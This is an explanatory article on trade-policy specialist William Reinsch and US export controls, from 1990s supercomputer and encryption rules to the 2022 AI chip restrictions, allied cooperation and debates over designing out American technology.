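# William Reinsch on Export Controls and Chip Restrictions in US–China AI Competition

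## Reinsch's career and the export policy he ran in the 1990s

William Alan Reinsch is an American trade-policy specialist who ran the US system of export controls under President Clinton and has written about them since. An export control requires a government licence before a listed product, software or know-how can go to certain countries, buyers or uses. Since October 2022, the United States has used export controls to keep the most advanced computer chips, and the machines that make them, out of China, largely because those chips are used to train and run artificial intelligence. Reinsch spent the 1990s loosening controls on the powerful computers of that time. His record is relevant to Washington's continuing disagreement over whether refusing to sell technology to China hurts China more than it hurts the American companies that make it.

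### How a US export control works

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces export controls on goods with both civilian and military uses. Its control list describes sensitive products by what they can do, such as how fast a computer runs. An exporter checks the product against the list and then the destination, since the same machine may need a licence for China but not for Canada. The buyer and the use also matter. An exporter who knows that a product will go into a nuclear weapons programme needs a licence even if the product would not otherwise require one. BIS decides on applications with help from the Departments of Defense, Energy and State, according to *Export Controls* (2002) by GAO, the audit agency of Congress. Some sales qualify for a licence exception, which lets the exporter ship without applying if it certifies that the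 sale meets the conditions.

Two additions, the Entity List and the foreign direct product rule, widen the system's reach. Exporters need a licence to send US goods to the foreign companies and other bodies on the Entity List, including goods that other buyers in the same country could get without one. The bureau began publishing these names in February 1997, while Reinsch ran it. The foreign direct product rule extends US licensing to goods made abroad with US technology, software or equipment. A chip made in Taiwan on American machines can therefore need a US licence before it goes to a Chinese buyer, even though it has never been in the United States.

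An export control has little effect when only one of several suppliers applies it, because the buyer can go to the others and the country that refused loses the sale. During the Cold War, the Western allies dealt with this through CoCom, a committee founded in 1949 whose members could block each other's exports to the Soviet bloc. CoCom ended in 1994. Under its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement of 1996, members agree on common control lists, but each makes its own licensing decisions. McLoughlin and Fergusson (2006) point out in *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy*, a report for Congress, that nothing in the Arrangement stops one member from selling what another has just refused to sell.

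### From the Senate to CSIS

Reinsch worked on Capitol Hill from 1973 to 1993, mostly for Senator John Heinz, a Republican, and then for Senator John D. Rockefeller IV, a Democrat. He then became Clinton's under secretary of commerce for export administration and ran the Bureau of Export Administration, as BIS was then called. After leaving office in 2001, he spent 15 years as president of the National Foreign Trade Council. Over the same period he sat on the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which Congress had set up in 2000 to study how trade with China affects American security. He later joined a Washington think tank, the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), where he held the Scholl Chair in International Business. CSIS's *William Alan Reinsch* page now lists him as senior adviser and Scholl Chair emeritus.

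The Council represents multinational companies on trade and tax policy, and stricter controls reduce such companies' sales. That interest is relevant when weighing what Reinsch said as its president. But he had already given Congress much the same argument for exports in 1998, when he was a government official.

Reinsch now writes a column on trade for CSIS most weeks and hosts a weekly podcast, *The Trade Guys*, with Scott Miller, who held the Scholl Chair before him. They discuss the week's trade news, which in 2026 has mostly been about tariffs, Canada and China. Export controls come up occasionally, most recently in an episode of 23 November 2026 that covered remote access, which means renting computing time on chips in another country.

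### Supercomputers

In the 1990s the government measured a computer's power in millions of theoretical operations per second, or MTOPS, and required a licence for exports above a set figure. In January 1996 it replaced the single figure with four tiers of countries. Canada, Japan and western Europe could buy any computer without a licence. China was in Tier 3 with Russia, India and Pakistan, where the threshold was lower for military buyers than for civilian ones. The figures in the table are from McLoughlin and Fergusson and from GAO. Those for 1992 and 1994 come from the general definition of a high-performance computer, before China had its own threshold.

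| Date | Licence needed above, civilian buyer (MTOPS) | Licence needed above, military buyer (MTOPS) |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 | 195 |
| 1994 | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| January 1996 | 7,000 | 2,000 |
| July 1999 (announced) | 12,300 | 6,500 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 (announced, under President Bush) | 190,000 | 190,000 |

GAO counted seven revisions to the threshold from 1993 to January 2002, which together raised it nearly a thousandfold. Faster chips explain only part of the rise, since chips that double in speed every eighteen months become about forty times as fast in eight years. Some of the rise corrected a threshold that was already out of date, and some reflected machines that join many processors together. The last increase, for instance, matched a server with 32 of Intel's new Itanium chips.

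Reinsch (1998), in *Testimony of William A. Reinsch*, gave a Senate subcommittee the full argument for raising the thresholds. He said factories were making chips of about 500 MTOPS by the million and chips of 1,800 MTOPS by the tens of thousands. A buyer could order machines that needed no licence and then add circuit boards until they ran at 5,000 or 6,000 MTOPS. Dealers abroad sold used machines, some of them over the internet. He concluded that a weapons laboratory with money and government backing could get almost anything much below 10,000 MTOPS. The Cold War rules had kept big machines that depended on the maker's support out of Soviet hands, and he thought the top of the range could still be controlled, though it now began at a higher performance level.

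He also argued that the computers mattered less than his critics supposed. American engineers had designed the tanks, aircraft and missiles then in service on machines of less than 1,000 MTOPS, and he considered software skill, manufacturing experience and good test data more important than speed. Computers, he said, were "not a choke point for military production." This argument is weaker for China than for a newcomer to nuclear weapons, because China already had data from nuclear tests. McLoughlin and Fergusson note that a country with such data can use fast computers to run fewer tests, or none, and to hide its progress.

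GAO's auditors testified at the same U.S. Senate hearing and disputed the evidence for the 1996 loosening, which rested on a study the government had commissioned from Stanford University. According to GAO's *Export Controls* (1998), the study lacked evidence that powerful computers were uncontrollable and had not examined what countries of concern could do with them. The testimony also reported that American manufacturers had lost no sales to foreign competitors in Tier 3 countries, and that China could not get machines above 2,000 MTOPS from foreign makers without restrictions.

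GAO and Reinsch were partly assessing different things. GAO asked whether anyone besides American companies made the machines. Reinsch thought that question was a leftover from the Cold War. American companies did dominate the market, he argued, but they sold so many computers in so many countries that the government could not track them all. Both could be right, and if they were, the case for loosening controls did not depend on foreign rivals, and the claim that controls were handing sales to those rivals had little support in 1998. Reinsch made that claim too, as a warning about what tighter controls would do.

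Members of Congress had more concrete worries about American computers reaching foreign military sites. In 1997 a Sun Microsystems computer, sold through a Hong Kong distributor without a licence, turned up at a military research institute in Changsha, China. It was returned to the United States that November. A Russian nuclear weapons centre acquired 16 IBM machines, and Russia took two years to agree to move them. The chairman of a U.S. House of Representatives committee later recalled the shock of learning that such machines had reached military sites in both countries without any government review. Until 1998, China refused to let American officials check where exported computers had gone.

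Representatives Floyd Spence, a Republican, and Ron Dellums, a Democrat, proposed bringing some of the controls back, and the industry fought them. In CCIA's *Don't Turn Back the Clock on Computer Exports* (1997), Ed Black, the trade association's president, called it futile to control technology that was already widely available. Congress passed a compromise in the defence act for fiscal 1998. Companies had to give notice before shipping a computer above 2,000 MTOPS to a Tier 3 country, and they needed a licence if the Secretary of Commerce, Defense, State or Energy objected within ten days. Officials had to check on each machine after delivery. The president could raise the notice level, but only after sending Congress a written justification and waiting six months.

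In 1999, a House committee led by Representative Christopher Cox took the criticism further. It found that Chinese buyers were evading the policy and linking cheaper machines together to gain computing power, and that the distinction between private and state-owned companies in China was too unclear for a rule based on civilian use to work. The administration accepted the need for inspections but argued that visiting every computer, regardless of the buyer, would waste effort.

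By December 2000 GAO had concluded that clustering, the linking of ordinary computers into one powerful system, had made the controls ineffective, and that MTOPS was an invalid measure. These findings came close to what Reinsch had told the Senate two years earlier. Yet GAO also found that both the Clinton and Bush administrations had failed to justify their increases as the law required, because they did not work through the military uses of the newly decontrolled machines. The 2002 increase assumed that ten companies would soon be selling 190,000-MTOPS servers, but GAO found only one that did. A Pentagon analysis of October 2001 had also concluded that clusters could not match a single large machine. Reinsch's bureau was probably right about where computing was heading, but it never properly documented its reasons for how far and how fast it relaxed the controls.

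### Encryption

On encryption, by contrast, Reinsch defended a control while industry told him that the product was already available everywhere. Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. Longer keys are stronger because each added bit doubles the time it takes to try every possible key. Police and intelligence agencies feared that strong encryption would prevent them from reading criminals' communications. The administration responded with key recovery, under which a third party holds a spare key and gives it to the authorities when they have legal grounds to ask.

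Americans could use any encryption at home. The government used export controls to influence domestic products, because few companies wanted to make separate versions for Americans and foreigners, as the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Technology* explains. A rule of 30 December 1996 moved commercial encryption from the State Department's weapons list to Reinsch's bureau. Companies could then export products with key recovery at any strength after one review. They could export products without it at up to 56 bits for two years, but only if they showed that they were building key recovery in.

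Reinsch (1997), in *Administration Encryption Policy*, defended this arrangement before the Senate Commerce Committee and opposed two bills that would have freed exports further. One of them, he said, appeared to decontrol even the strongest products and would have ruled out key recovery even as an option. He stressed that the system was voluntary. To show that it was working, he cited almost 400 licence applications in two months, for exports worth nearly $500 million, and plans from twelve companies to market key-recovery products. Those figures show that companies wanted to export, but they give little indication of whether customers abroad wanted key-recovery products, because filing a plan was how companies got permission to export.

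The policy did not last. A 1997 survey found 656 foreign encryption products from 29 countries. The American owner of Pretty Good Privacy, an encryption program it could not legally export, had a Swiss company write a version from specifications in a published book. In 1998 the commerce secretary, William Daley, called the policy right but its implementation a failure. Later that year the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a privacy group, broke a 56-bit key with equipment that cost less than $250,000. In September 1998 the administration said it would drop the key-recovery condition for 56-bit products, and in January 2000 the Commerce Department let companies export encryption of any strength without key recovery, with some exceptions. The Congressional Research Service judged that industry had got what it wanted. Privacy groups were still worried about surveillance.

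### The Council and the Commission

At the Council and on the Commission, Reinsch argued against controls and sanctions that the United States applies alone. The Council was also home to USA\*Engage, a business coalition that opposed unilateral sanctions. He set out his objections most fully in a dissent to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2002 Annual Report to Congress* (2002), which the other eleven commissioners supported. Unilateral measures, he wrote, "almost always fail because they ignore the realities of commerce in a globalized world." In his view, European and Asian competitors pick up the business that American companies leave behind, and the measure does not achieve its aim. He added that such policies discourage American companies from working in China, where he believed their presence would eventually lead to a more democratic country.

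His colleagues had written that fast computers could save China billions of dollars in weapons research and let it simulate nuclear tests in secret. Reinsch replied that their pages on computers showed a Cold War mentality and ignored how far the technology had spread. He had already objected to comparing China to the Soviet Union while in office. According to *Commerce Under Sec. Reinsch on China Export Controls*, he told the Joint Economic Committee that some in Congress had decided to treat the two countries alike.

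By 2006 the Bush administration was proposing new licence requirements for goods that an exporter knew would go to a "military end use" in China. In *Remarks to the Practicing Law Institute by Bill Reinsch*, Reinsch (2006) objected that many of the 47 listed items were made outside the United States, some of them in China, and that foreign customers would replace American parts to avoid the rule. He favoured the field's slogan of higher fences around fewer items, which he had used many times. But he acknowledged that nobody agreed on which items to control beyond nuclear components and stealth technology.

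His view of China hardened later. As vice chairman of the Commission in 2014, he attached separate views to its annual report, which The Washington Times (2014) treated as a mea culpa. He wrote that he had always been an optimist about the relationship and that this was becoming untenable. The hoped-for reforms had not come, and the new leadership was more aggressive towards its neighbours and quicker to silence critics at home. When the newspaper asked whether he had changed his mind, he answered, "it's because the Chinese changed theirs." His change of view undercuts the political argument of his 2002 dissent, though not the commercial one.

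### Running faster

These positions share an idea Reinsch calls "running faster", in which American companies sell China older technology and spend the revenue on research that keeps them ahead. The phrase appears in his 2002 dissent, but he traced the reasoning to William Perry, Clinton's defence secretary. By Reinsch's 2006 account, the armed forces had stopped relying on specially made electronics and were buying commercial products. The companies that made those products stayed ahead by investing their profits, much of them earned abroad, in the next generation. On this view, exports pay for the technology that the Pentagon later buys, and a control that cuts exports can leave the military worse equipped.

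In a late 2022 column for CSIS, *Export Controls*, Reinsch added a second benefit. Because Chinese companies could get older American technology fairly easily, they stayed partly dependent on it, which for some years slowed their efforts to develop their own. He also raised the objection that the sales may have given China what it needed to build its own industry, citing the line often attributed to Lenin about capitalists who sell the rope that will hang them. He granted "some truth to that," but he wanted it weighed against what the revenue did for American companies. He also noted that many of China's gains came from theft and illegal purchases, which would have happened under any policy.

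He did not quantify either side of that balance, and neither did the government of the time. GAO's *Export Controls* (April 2002), on China's semiconductor industry, found that US agencies had never assessed how the chip-related exports they were licensing cumulatively affected national security. The claim that running faster served the country well therefore rests on the lead the United States kept through those years, and the policy was only one of several possible causes of that lead.

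Reinsch wrote the column weeks after the October 2022 chip rules had ended what he called "a 30-year policy I had a hand in creating." He had mixed feelings and did not call for the policy's return. He wrote that it had been "running out of gas" because China had decided years earlier to develop its own technology and companies, regardless of what the United States was willing to sell.

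## The October 2022 chip rules and the search for allied support

By 2020, two years before the chip rules replaced it, Reinsch had decided that the old policy of keeping rivals a generation or two behind needed rethinking. In CSIS's *Trade Controls Are a Limited Tool of Foreign Policy* (2020), he wrote that the policy had worked while rivals could not build their own technology, but that China now had both the means and the intention to do so. He argued that any new policy should have modest goals, because controls could not keep everything from China but could make it wait ten years instead of five for a technology and pay ten times what it had budgeted.

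### The 2018 Act, ZTE and Huawei

The Export Control Reform Act, which became law on 13 August 2018, gave BIS's controls a permanent legal basis. It also required the bureau to lead a government-wide search for "emerging" and "foundational" technologies essential to national security, as Akin Gump's *The Export Control Reform Act and Possible New Controls* (2018) explains. BIS then had to require licences for them even if no other country did, according to Crowell & Moring's *Plugging the Gaps on Transfers of U.S. Sensitive Emerging Technology*. The search moved slowly. Eric Hirschhorn, who had once held the same post as Reinsch, suggested in *Export Controls on Emerging and Foundational Technologies* that almost no technologies belonged on the list Congress had ordered.

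Some critics of BIS wanted it to use the Act to treat semiconductors as a foundational technology and bring older chips back under control. Reinsch objected in CSIS's *Export Control Policy Rears Its Ugly Head Once Again* (2021) that it was too late to keep older chips from China and that losing the sales would work against running faster. He wrote that China was both the chip companies' biggest threat and their best customer.

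The first Trump administration mostly targeted individual companies. In April 2018 the Commerce Department cut off ZTE, a Chinese maker of phones and network equipment, from American parts and software because ZTE had broken a settlement over earlier export violations. *Commerce Lifts Ban on ZTE* recounts that President Trump then tweeted that the department should get ZTE back in business, and that the department reached a new settlement with the company by June. Reinsch returned to the episode in 2022, when *The Wall Street Journal* published complaints, largely from former Trump officials, that BIS approved too many exports to China. In CSIS's *The Rant Continues*, he answered that Trump had personally ordered the relief for ZTE and had also ordered licences for Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company. He also thought the critics had misread the approval rate, which had stayed at around 90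 percent for at least 30 years because companies do not apply for licences they expect BIS to refuse.

Huawei became the test of how far US rules could reach abroad. BIS put the company and 68 of its foreign affiliates on the Entity List in May 2019 and added 46 more that August (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2020). The listing covered goods made outside the United States only if controlled American content exceeded 25 percent, so a foreign factory could freely ship Huawei a component with 20 percent. In early 2020 the Commerce Department's leaders wanted to cut the limit to 10 percent and count all American content. The Pentagon opposed them, which reversed the two departments' usual roles. Reinsch sided with the Pentagon in CSIS's *Walk the Line*, again citing William Perry's reasoning about exports and the armed forces.

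In May 2020, BIS extended the foreign direct product rule to chips made abroad for Huawei (Congressional Research Service, *U.S. Export Controls and China*, 2025). Reinsch acknowledged in 2021 that such tools had given the government more effective control over foreign production, but he still expected cooperation with allies to achieve more than American law alone.

### What the October 2022 rules restricted

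By the summer of 2022, Reinsch saw signs of a larger change. American officials were pressing ASML, the Dutch company that leads the market for lithography machines, which print circuits onto chips, to stop selling some of its older models to China. In the first part of CSIS's *Meeting the Technology Transfer Challenge*, he took this to mean that the Biden administration no longer wanted only to keep China behind and now hoped to reduce what it could already do. He approved of controlling tools, because a country that can make its own chips no longer has to buy them. He was less sure about denying China tools it already had. Reports that it was making seven-nanometre chips suggested that the effort might have come too late. (A smaller number of nanometres denotes a more advanced generation.)

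On 7 October 2022, BIS issued new rules requiring licences for exports to China of the most powerful chips for AI and supercomputing, software used to design such chips, and advanced chipmaking equipment. In some cases officials would presume that a licence should be refused. The rules also restricted "US persons" from helping Chinese plants make advanced chips or keep the machines running.

This still let an American toolmaker supply an advanced Chinese plant with machines built abroad, provided no US person helped to make, sell, install or service them. BIS closed this gap in 2024 by extending the foreign direct product rule to chipmaking equipment, as CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* explains.

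In CSIS's *Export Control*, his first column on the rules, Reinsch expected controls to become even broader. Under China's policy of civil-military fusion, the state may call on civilian companies to support the armed forces. He concluded that China no longer had any reliable civilian buyers, and that separating civilian from military buyers was "no longer viable." This was a considerable concession, because his own 1996 computer rules had depended on that distinction. He thought abandoning it would be a move back towards the blanket controls of the Cold War.

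### A ceiling that does not move

Reinsch put most weight on a less obvious feature of the October 2022 rules, a threshold that the administration did not intend to move. Under the old policy, BIS raised its thresholds as technology advanced, and each increase released an older generation for export. Reinsch and his CSIS colleague Emily Benson called this approach a deliberate moving target in the Hinrich Foundation's *Chipping away at global semiconductor supply chains* (2023). As ordinary chips improve, more of them cross the fixed threshold each year, which makes the controls harder to enforce and more expensive for American companies.

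The set of controlled chips can also grow because BIS changes the rule, as it did with Nvidia's A800, a graphics processor of the kind used to train AI. The 2022 rule covered chips that reached both a score of 4,800 for processing power and a speed of 600 gigabytes per second for the link through which a chip exchanges data with others. Link speed matters because developers train large AI models on thousands of connected chips. The rule covered Nvidia's A100, so the company made the A800 for China with the link cut from 600 to 400 gigabytes per second, which kept it outside the rule. In October 2023 BIS dropped the link-speed limit, and the unchanged A800 needed a licence too. Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, said that if a company redesigned a chip around a particular limit so that it could still do AI work, she would control it the next day.

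A fixed threshold brings more chips under the controls as performance improves, without any new rule. If a mid-range chip scores 1,200 for processing power and its maker doubles the score every two years, the latest version will reach the original threshold of 4,800 after four years. Under the old policy, BIS would probably have raised the threshold by then, as it repeatedly did for computers in the 1990s.

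Most of the visible growth in the controls through the end of 2024 came from stricter rules. The 2023 revision also covered chips with a score as low as 1,600 if they packed enough processing power into a small area. In 2024 BIS added high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that supplies AI processors with data, and tools that can make both older and advanced chips. It also put 140 more Chinese companies on the Entity List. Reinsch had warned in late 2022 that adding items could quickly make the rule unwieldy, and this came true sooner than his point about the ceiling, which he expected to take a few years.

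The growth is hard to reconcile with the administration's own description of its policy as a "small yard" with a "high fence". *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025) explains that Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, used the phrase to mean strict controls on a few advanced technologies with military uses and open trade in the rest. The phrase resembles Reinsch's long-standing slogan of higher fences around fewer items. He argued that a government that tries to control everything ends up controlling nothing, because it cannot enforce the rules. By December 2024, the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, had published *Goodbye to Small Yard, High Fence* (2024). Triolo, in *Rethinking the “Small Yard, High Fence” Framework*, likewise argues that the controls have gradually spread across large parts of the chip and advanced computing industries.

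### Mixed feelings and a gamble

In his first column on the rules, Reinsch saw a benefit in denying China technology for AI and supercomputing with military and human-rights implications. But he also saw that lost sales might slow American research and that the rules gave China more incentive to develop its own technology. He expected the administration to reply that the controls were airtight. He thought it had closed loopholes better than its predecessor, but that some goods would always get through, especially if other countries cooperated reluctantly. He was impatient both with hawks in Washington, who he felt could not explain away the economic damage their proposals would do, and with businesses, which he felt could not claim that the old policy still worked.

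In his second column for CSIS, published nearly two months after the announcement, Reinsch admitted his mixed feelings and reported that most close observers considered the rule "relatively airtight." They thought the combined limits on chips, equipment and personnel would probably deny China the computing power that worried the US government. The immediate effect was narrow, since the rule covered less than 1 percent of chips being sold. If that figure counts chips rather than their value, it understates the commercial stakes, because the most advanced chips are among the most expensive. Reinsch put the loss from lower sales to China at $4–6 billion, mostly in chipmaking equipment, but gave no source for the estimate.

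He then asked four questions about the longer term:

- How would the change affect American companies' revenue and their investment in new products?
- Would China speed up the development of its own technology?
- Would other countries design American technology out of their products to escape future controls?
- Would other countries try to compete in the industry themselves?

Reinsch was confident that revenue would fall and that China would move faster, but he was less sure how much the lost revenue would reduce investment. He thought a fixed ceiling had certainly created an incentive for designing out. He also thought other countries would be tempted to take the Chinese sales that American companies were giving up, but he did not expect new competitors soon, because chipmaking requires so much capital and expertise.

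Reinsch called the rule "a gamble." He wrote that it would achieve its objective in the short run but could leave the United States weaker in the long run. He did not estimate how likely that was, but said the answer would be clear in a few years. In a 2026 CSIS column, *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma*, he listed semiconductors and chipmaking equipment among the technologies for which strict American controls had encouraged buyers and other countries to turn to alternatives.

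### Why the outcome depends on allies

Reinsch thought the gamble depended heavily on the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. The Dutch company ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron are large makers of chipmaking equipment. South Korea's Samsung and SK Hynix lead in memory chips, and Taiwan's factories make advanced chips for companies around the world. If these suppliers kept selling, Reinsch expected the rules to fail as any unilateral control would. Following Hirschhorn, he compared such controls to damming half a river. In *The Rant Continues*, a few weeks before the rules, he had praised BIS for trying to dam the whole river, so he was surprised when the administration announced the rules before securing the allies' support.

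The Wassenaar Arrangement could not provide that support. In the second part of CSIS's *Meeting the Technology Transfer Challenge*, Reinsch wrote that Russia's membership probably made agreement on new controls impossible. Members also make decisions at only one meeting a year and can take years to put them into national rules. This was a serious obstacle because, as Wolf and Weinstein point out, allied governments until recently limited their controls largely or entirely to items listed by Wassenaar and the three other international regimes, which cover missiles, nuclear goods, and chemical and biological weapons.

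Alan Estevez, who ran BIS under Biden, therefore wanted a fifth regime, with a small membership of countries that make the most advanced technology. Reinsch supported the idea but warned Estevez to expect "a long slog." He recalled that some CoCom countries had agreed to control a technology only once they dominated the market for it, and selling to China was worth far more than selling to the Soviet Union had been. In *Optimizing U.S. Export Controls for Critical and Emerging Technologies*, Reinsch, Denamiel and Schleich later proposed their own regime, which would coordinate governance and controls and help members build the capacity to apply them.

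There is still a reasonable case for the United States acting first. Negotiations take time, and the Congressional Research Service notes that advance signs of a control may let Chinese companies stockpile equipment and chips. According to CNAS (2026), no ally wants to be the first to give up the Chinese market, so some country has to accept the cost of going first. The United States could also do more alone on AI chips than on chipmaking machines, because American companies such as Nvidia and AMD led the AI chip market.

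### From tacit cooperation to the MATCH Act

In his second column, Reinsch predicted that the allies would "likely cooperate tacitly" but without the open agreement Washington wanted, because they were watching their own commercial interests and keeping their options open. In March 2023, the Netherlands agreed to restrict exports of ASML's most advanced deep ultraviolet (DUV) lithography machines. China already could not buy the company's top models, which use extreme ultraviolet light. By July, Japan had also added controls. The Congressional Research Service attributes both countries' controls to terms the US government negotiated.

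Reinsch was right that the allies would cooperate, but they did so more openly than he expected. His caution about their commercial interests has held up better, since differences between the American and allied rules persist. The allies followed after the United States acted, which gives some support to the case for acting first, although American officials had been pressing ASML before October 2022, and the Dutch might have agreed anyway.

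South Korea and Taiwan were still under pressure to join in July 2023, according to Reinsch and Benson. Washington exempted some foreign-owned plants in China from certain controls and later offered carve-outs to encourage South Korea and others to align their rules. But its 2024 memory controls also covered South Korean companies operating in China. In September 2025 BIS removed Samsung's and SK Hynix's named Chinese plants from a programme that let them receive certain goods without individual licences, effective at the end of that year.

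Members of Congress now want to force the allies to go further. Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion* reports that the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act would ban exports of DUV lithography machines to all of China and name five Chinese chip companies as restricted in the law itself. Allies would have 150 days to adopt equivalent controls. If they made too little progress, the commerce secretary would have to apply the foreign direct product rule to their companies, though a national security waiver could allow more time for talks. In Senate Democrats' *Leader Schumer and Senators Kim, Ricketts, Risch Introduce MATCH Act*, Senator Pete Ricketts, a Republican sponsor, argues that American limits on chipmaking equipment are stricter than those of close allies and put American companies last.

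The bill reached the House on 2 April 2026, and the Foreign Affairs Committee advanced it on 22 April, according to AIP's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act of 2026* (2026). That month Reinsch and Miller discussed it with Kate Koren of CSIS on their podcast, in the CSIS episode *Talking Export Control Alignment, New 232s, and Trump's Budget Request*. The deadline is backed by the threat of an extraterritorial rule, the kind of measure that Reinsch in 2021 had ranked below working with allies. But CNAS sees such rules as a source of enormous leverage, because chipmakers everywhere rely on American technology.

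The Dutch government has openly resisted the MATCH Act, a US bill that would stop ASML from selling or servicing machines in China and put up to $9 billion in sales at risk, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026). Quell (2026), in *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales*, reported on 26 November that the trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, had told parliament the Netherlands "will not be dictated to." A week later the prime minister, Rob Jetten, called the restrictions "extremely unwise" beside President Macron in Paris, according to The Hague Insider's *Dutch Prime Minister Jetten calls US MATCH Act chip restrictions 'extremely unwise'* (2026). With a vote in Congress approaching, Jetten then said he would appeal directly to its members, according to The Hague Insider's *Dutch Prime Minister Jetten takes fight over MATCH Act and ASML* (2026).

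## Whether controls work: Chinese substitutes and the loss of American suppliers

Reinsch's main argument against broad export controls builds on his case for running faster. He argues that controls cut American companies' sales and therefore their research spending. Chinese companies build substitutes for products they can no longer rely on buying, while companies in other countries take American parts out of their products so that US rules do not apply. American companies then lose those customers for good. If every step holds, a policy meant to protect the American lead ends up reducing it, but the evidence is much better for some steps than for others.

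In *Designing Out U.S. Technology*, a CSIS column from two years after the October 2022 rules, Reinsch distinguished "designing out" American technology from "designing around" it, which means developing a new technology that makes the American one unnecessary. For example, a Chinese chip plant designs out American technology when it buys a Japanese etching machine instead of an American one, while a company designs around it by linking several ordinary chips so that they perform like one restricted chip.

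### The satellite precedent

In 2000 Reinsch was already warning about designing out, using communications satellites as his example. In March 1999 Congress had moved the licensing of commercial satellites from his bureau to the State Department, which treated them as weapons under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR). Two American companies had allegedly helped China work out why its rockets had failed while carrying American satellites. Under ITAR, exporters needed a licence even for Britain or Japan. Foreign manufacturers also needed US approval to sell any product containing a listed American part, however small.

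Reinsch (2000), in *U.S. Satellite Export Policy*, gave a Senate subcommittee the example of DaimlerChrysler Aerospace, which used a plastic film in a satellite it was building in Germany. The whole satellite needed a State Department licence if the film came from an American supplier, but not if it came from a British one. The company had told several American suppliers that it was under instructions to find European ones. American satellite exports fell from $1.06 billion in 1998 to $637 million in 1999, and Reinsch said the new rules bore "some of the responsibility."

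By 2011 Reinsch was more definite, describing the lost business in Satellite Today's *Recovering from ITAR Possibly Tough for U.S. Satellite Industry* as "market share that is permanently lost." By then a European manufacturer had built "ITAR-free" satellites with no American parts. The operator Eutelsat ordered two, which gave it the option of launching from China. Astrium, a rival European manufacturer, considered such satellites a niche product and thought leaving out American parts lowered their quality.

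| Period | US share of the satellite market |
|---|---|
| 1996–1998 | 63% |
| 1998 | 73% |
| 1999 | 62% |
| Three quarters to mid-2000 | 52% |
| 2000 | 45% |
| 2002–2005 | 41% |
| 2011 | just above 50% |
| 2013 | 69% |

The 73, 62 and 52 percent figures are the industry's own, which Reinsch reported to the Senate. The 2000 figure comes from a study described in the Los Angeles Times article *Satellite-Export Curbs Hurting U.S. Makers, Study Says*, and the 2011 figure comes from Satellite Today. The rest are from Hoffner's *The Myth of “ITAR-Free”* (2020). These sources do not all measure the same thing, and even the starting point is uncertain, since The Space Review puts the pre-1999 average at 83 percent.

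Hoffner, whose paper CSIS published, thinks the usual account exaggerates the effect of the controls. The American share recovered to 69 percent in 2013, while satellites were still under the arms rules. Industry statistics also count a satellite's revenue in the year of its launch, often three years or more after the order. If the early figures followed that practice, customers had placed many of the orders behind the 1999 and 2000 decline before Congress acted. The dot-com collapse then bankrupted several American satellite operators. By 2013 Thales Alenia Space had dropped its ITAR-free line, and the State Department found that the most profitable model had always contained controlled American parts.

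The satellite case is good evidence that strict rules lead foreign manufacturers to drop American parts. In a 2014 Commerce Department survey that Hoffner cites, 257 companies, or 22.5 percent of those answering, reported that US controls had encouraged foreign organisations to design out or avoid American products. There is little evidence in the case that the loss was permanent, because the overall American share recovered, although Hoffner accepts that it might have been higher under looser rules. The case also gives little support to the claim that lost sales reduce research, since only about 10 percent of companies said that the controls had changed their research spending.

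### Packaging and chipmaking equipment

In 2024 CSIS began a four-part series in which Reinsch and junior colleagues looked for the same pattern in the chip industry. They planned reports on packaging, chipmaking tools, subcomponents and design. Two American toolmakers, Applied Materials and Onto Innovation, helped fund the reports on packaging, tools and design. Both companies have a commercial interest in looser controls. This matters most for the tools report, because much of its evidence comes from interviews with companies in the industry.

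The series opened in October 2024 with Whitney, Schleich and Reinsch, in *The Double-Edged Sword of Semiconductor Export Controls*, on advanced packaging. Packaging was once a cheap final step in making a chip. Advanced packaging joins several small chips, called chiplets, so that they work as one, and a set of less capable chips can then match a leading one. Reinsch's column on the report gave three Chinese examples:

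- Huawei and its design arm HiSilicon began exploring stacked chips in 2022 as a way round US sanctions.
- YMTC, China's leading maker of flash memory, used advanced packaging that year to produce a cutting-edge memory chip.
- The Jasminer X4, a chip for mining cryptocurrency, stacks processing circuits on top of memory.

These examples of designing around are convincing, but they provide little evidence about the effect of the October 2022 rules. Huawei and YMTC were doing this work in the year the rules came out, and Huawei had been under US restrictions since 2019. The report recommended closer cooperation with allies and measures to limit the harm to American companies.

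Reinsch, Whitney and Schleich combined public data with interviews for their November 2024 report on chipmaking equipment. The Chinese-made share of China's chipmaking tools rose from 21 percent in 2022 to 40 percent in 2023. From January to August 2023, Chinese toolmakers won 47 percent of the equipment tenders from China's chip plants. Revenue at Naura, one of the two leading Chinese toolmakers, grew by about half that year. Some companies said officials were telling plants to buy most of their equipment from an approved list of domestic suppliers, even where the machines performed worse. The risk to American companies was greatest in machines that deposit material on a wafer, etch it away, inspect the result or test the chips.

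The controls also cost American companies sales that the rules still allowed. Chinese buyers worried that Washington would restrict more products later, and some American suppliers avoided legal sales for fear of accidentally breaking complicated rules. Foreign competitors used this in their marketing. One person in the industry described a Japanese toolmaker that was removing American components and advertising its machines as outside US jurisdiction. Dutch and Japanese companies had another advantage because they could keep service engineers inside Chinese plants.

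American toolmakers were selling more to China at the time, which is a difficulty for Reinsch's argument. China was the largest market for Applied Materials, KLA and Lam Research in their 2023 financial years. Chinese buyers accounted for 45 percent of the revenue of major Western toolmakers in early 2024, nearly double their share a year earlier. Reinsch and his colleagues attributed the growth to a building boom and to stockpiling ahead of new restrictions, and argued that the American share was shrinking as the market grew. Companies told them that sales would have risen faster without designing out. But Reinsch and his colleagues conceded that there is not enough public data on market shares to estimate how far foreign companies have replaced American ones.

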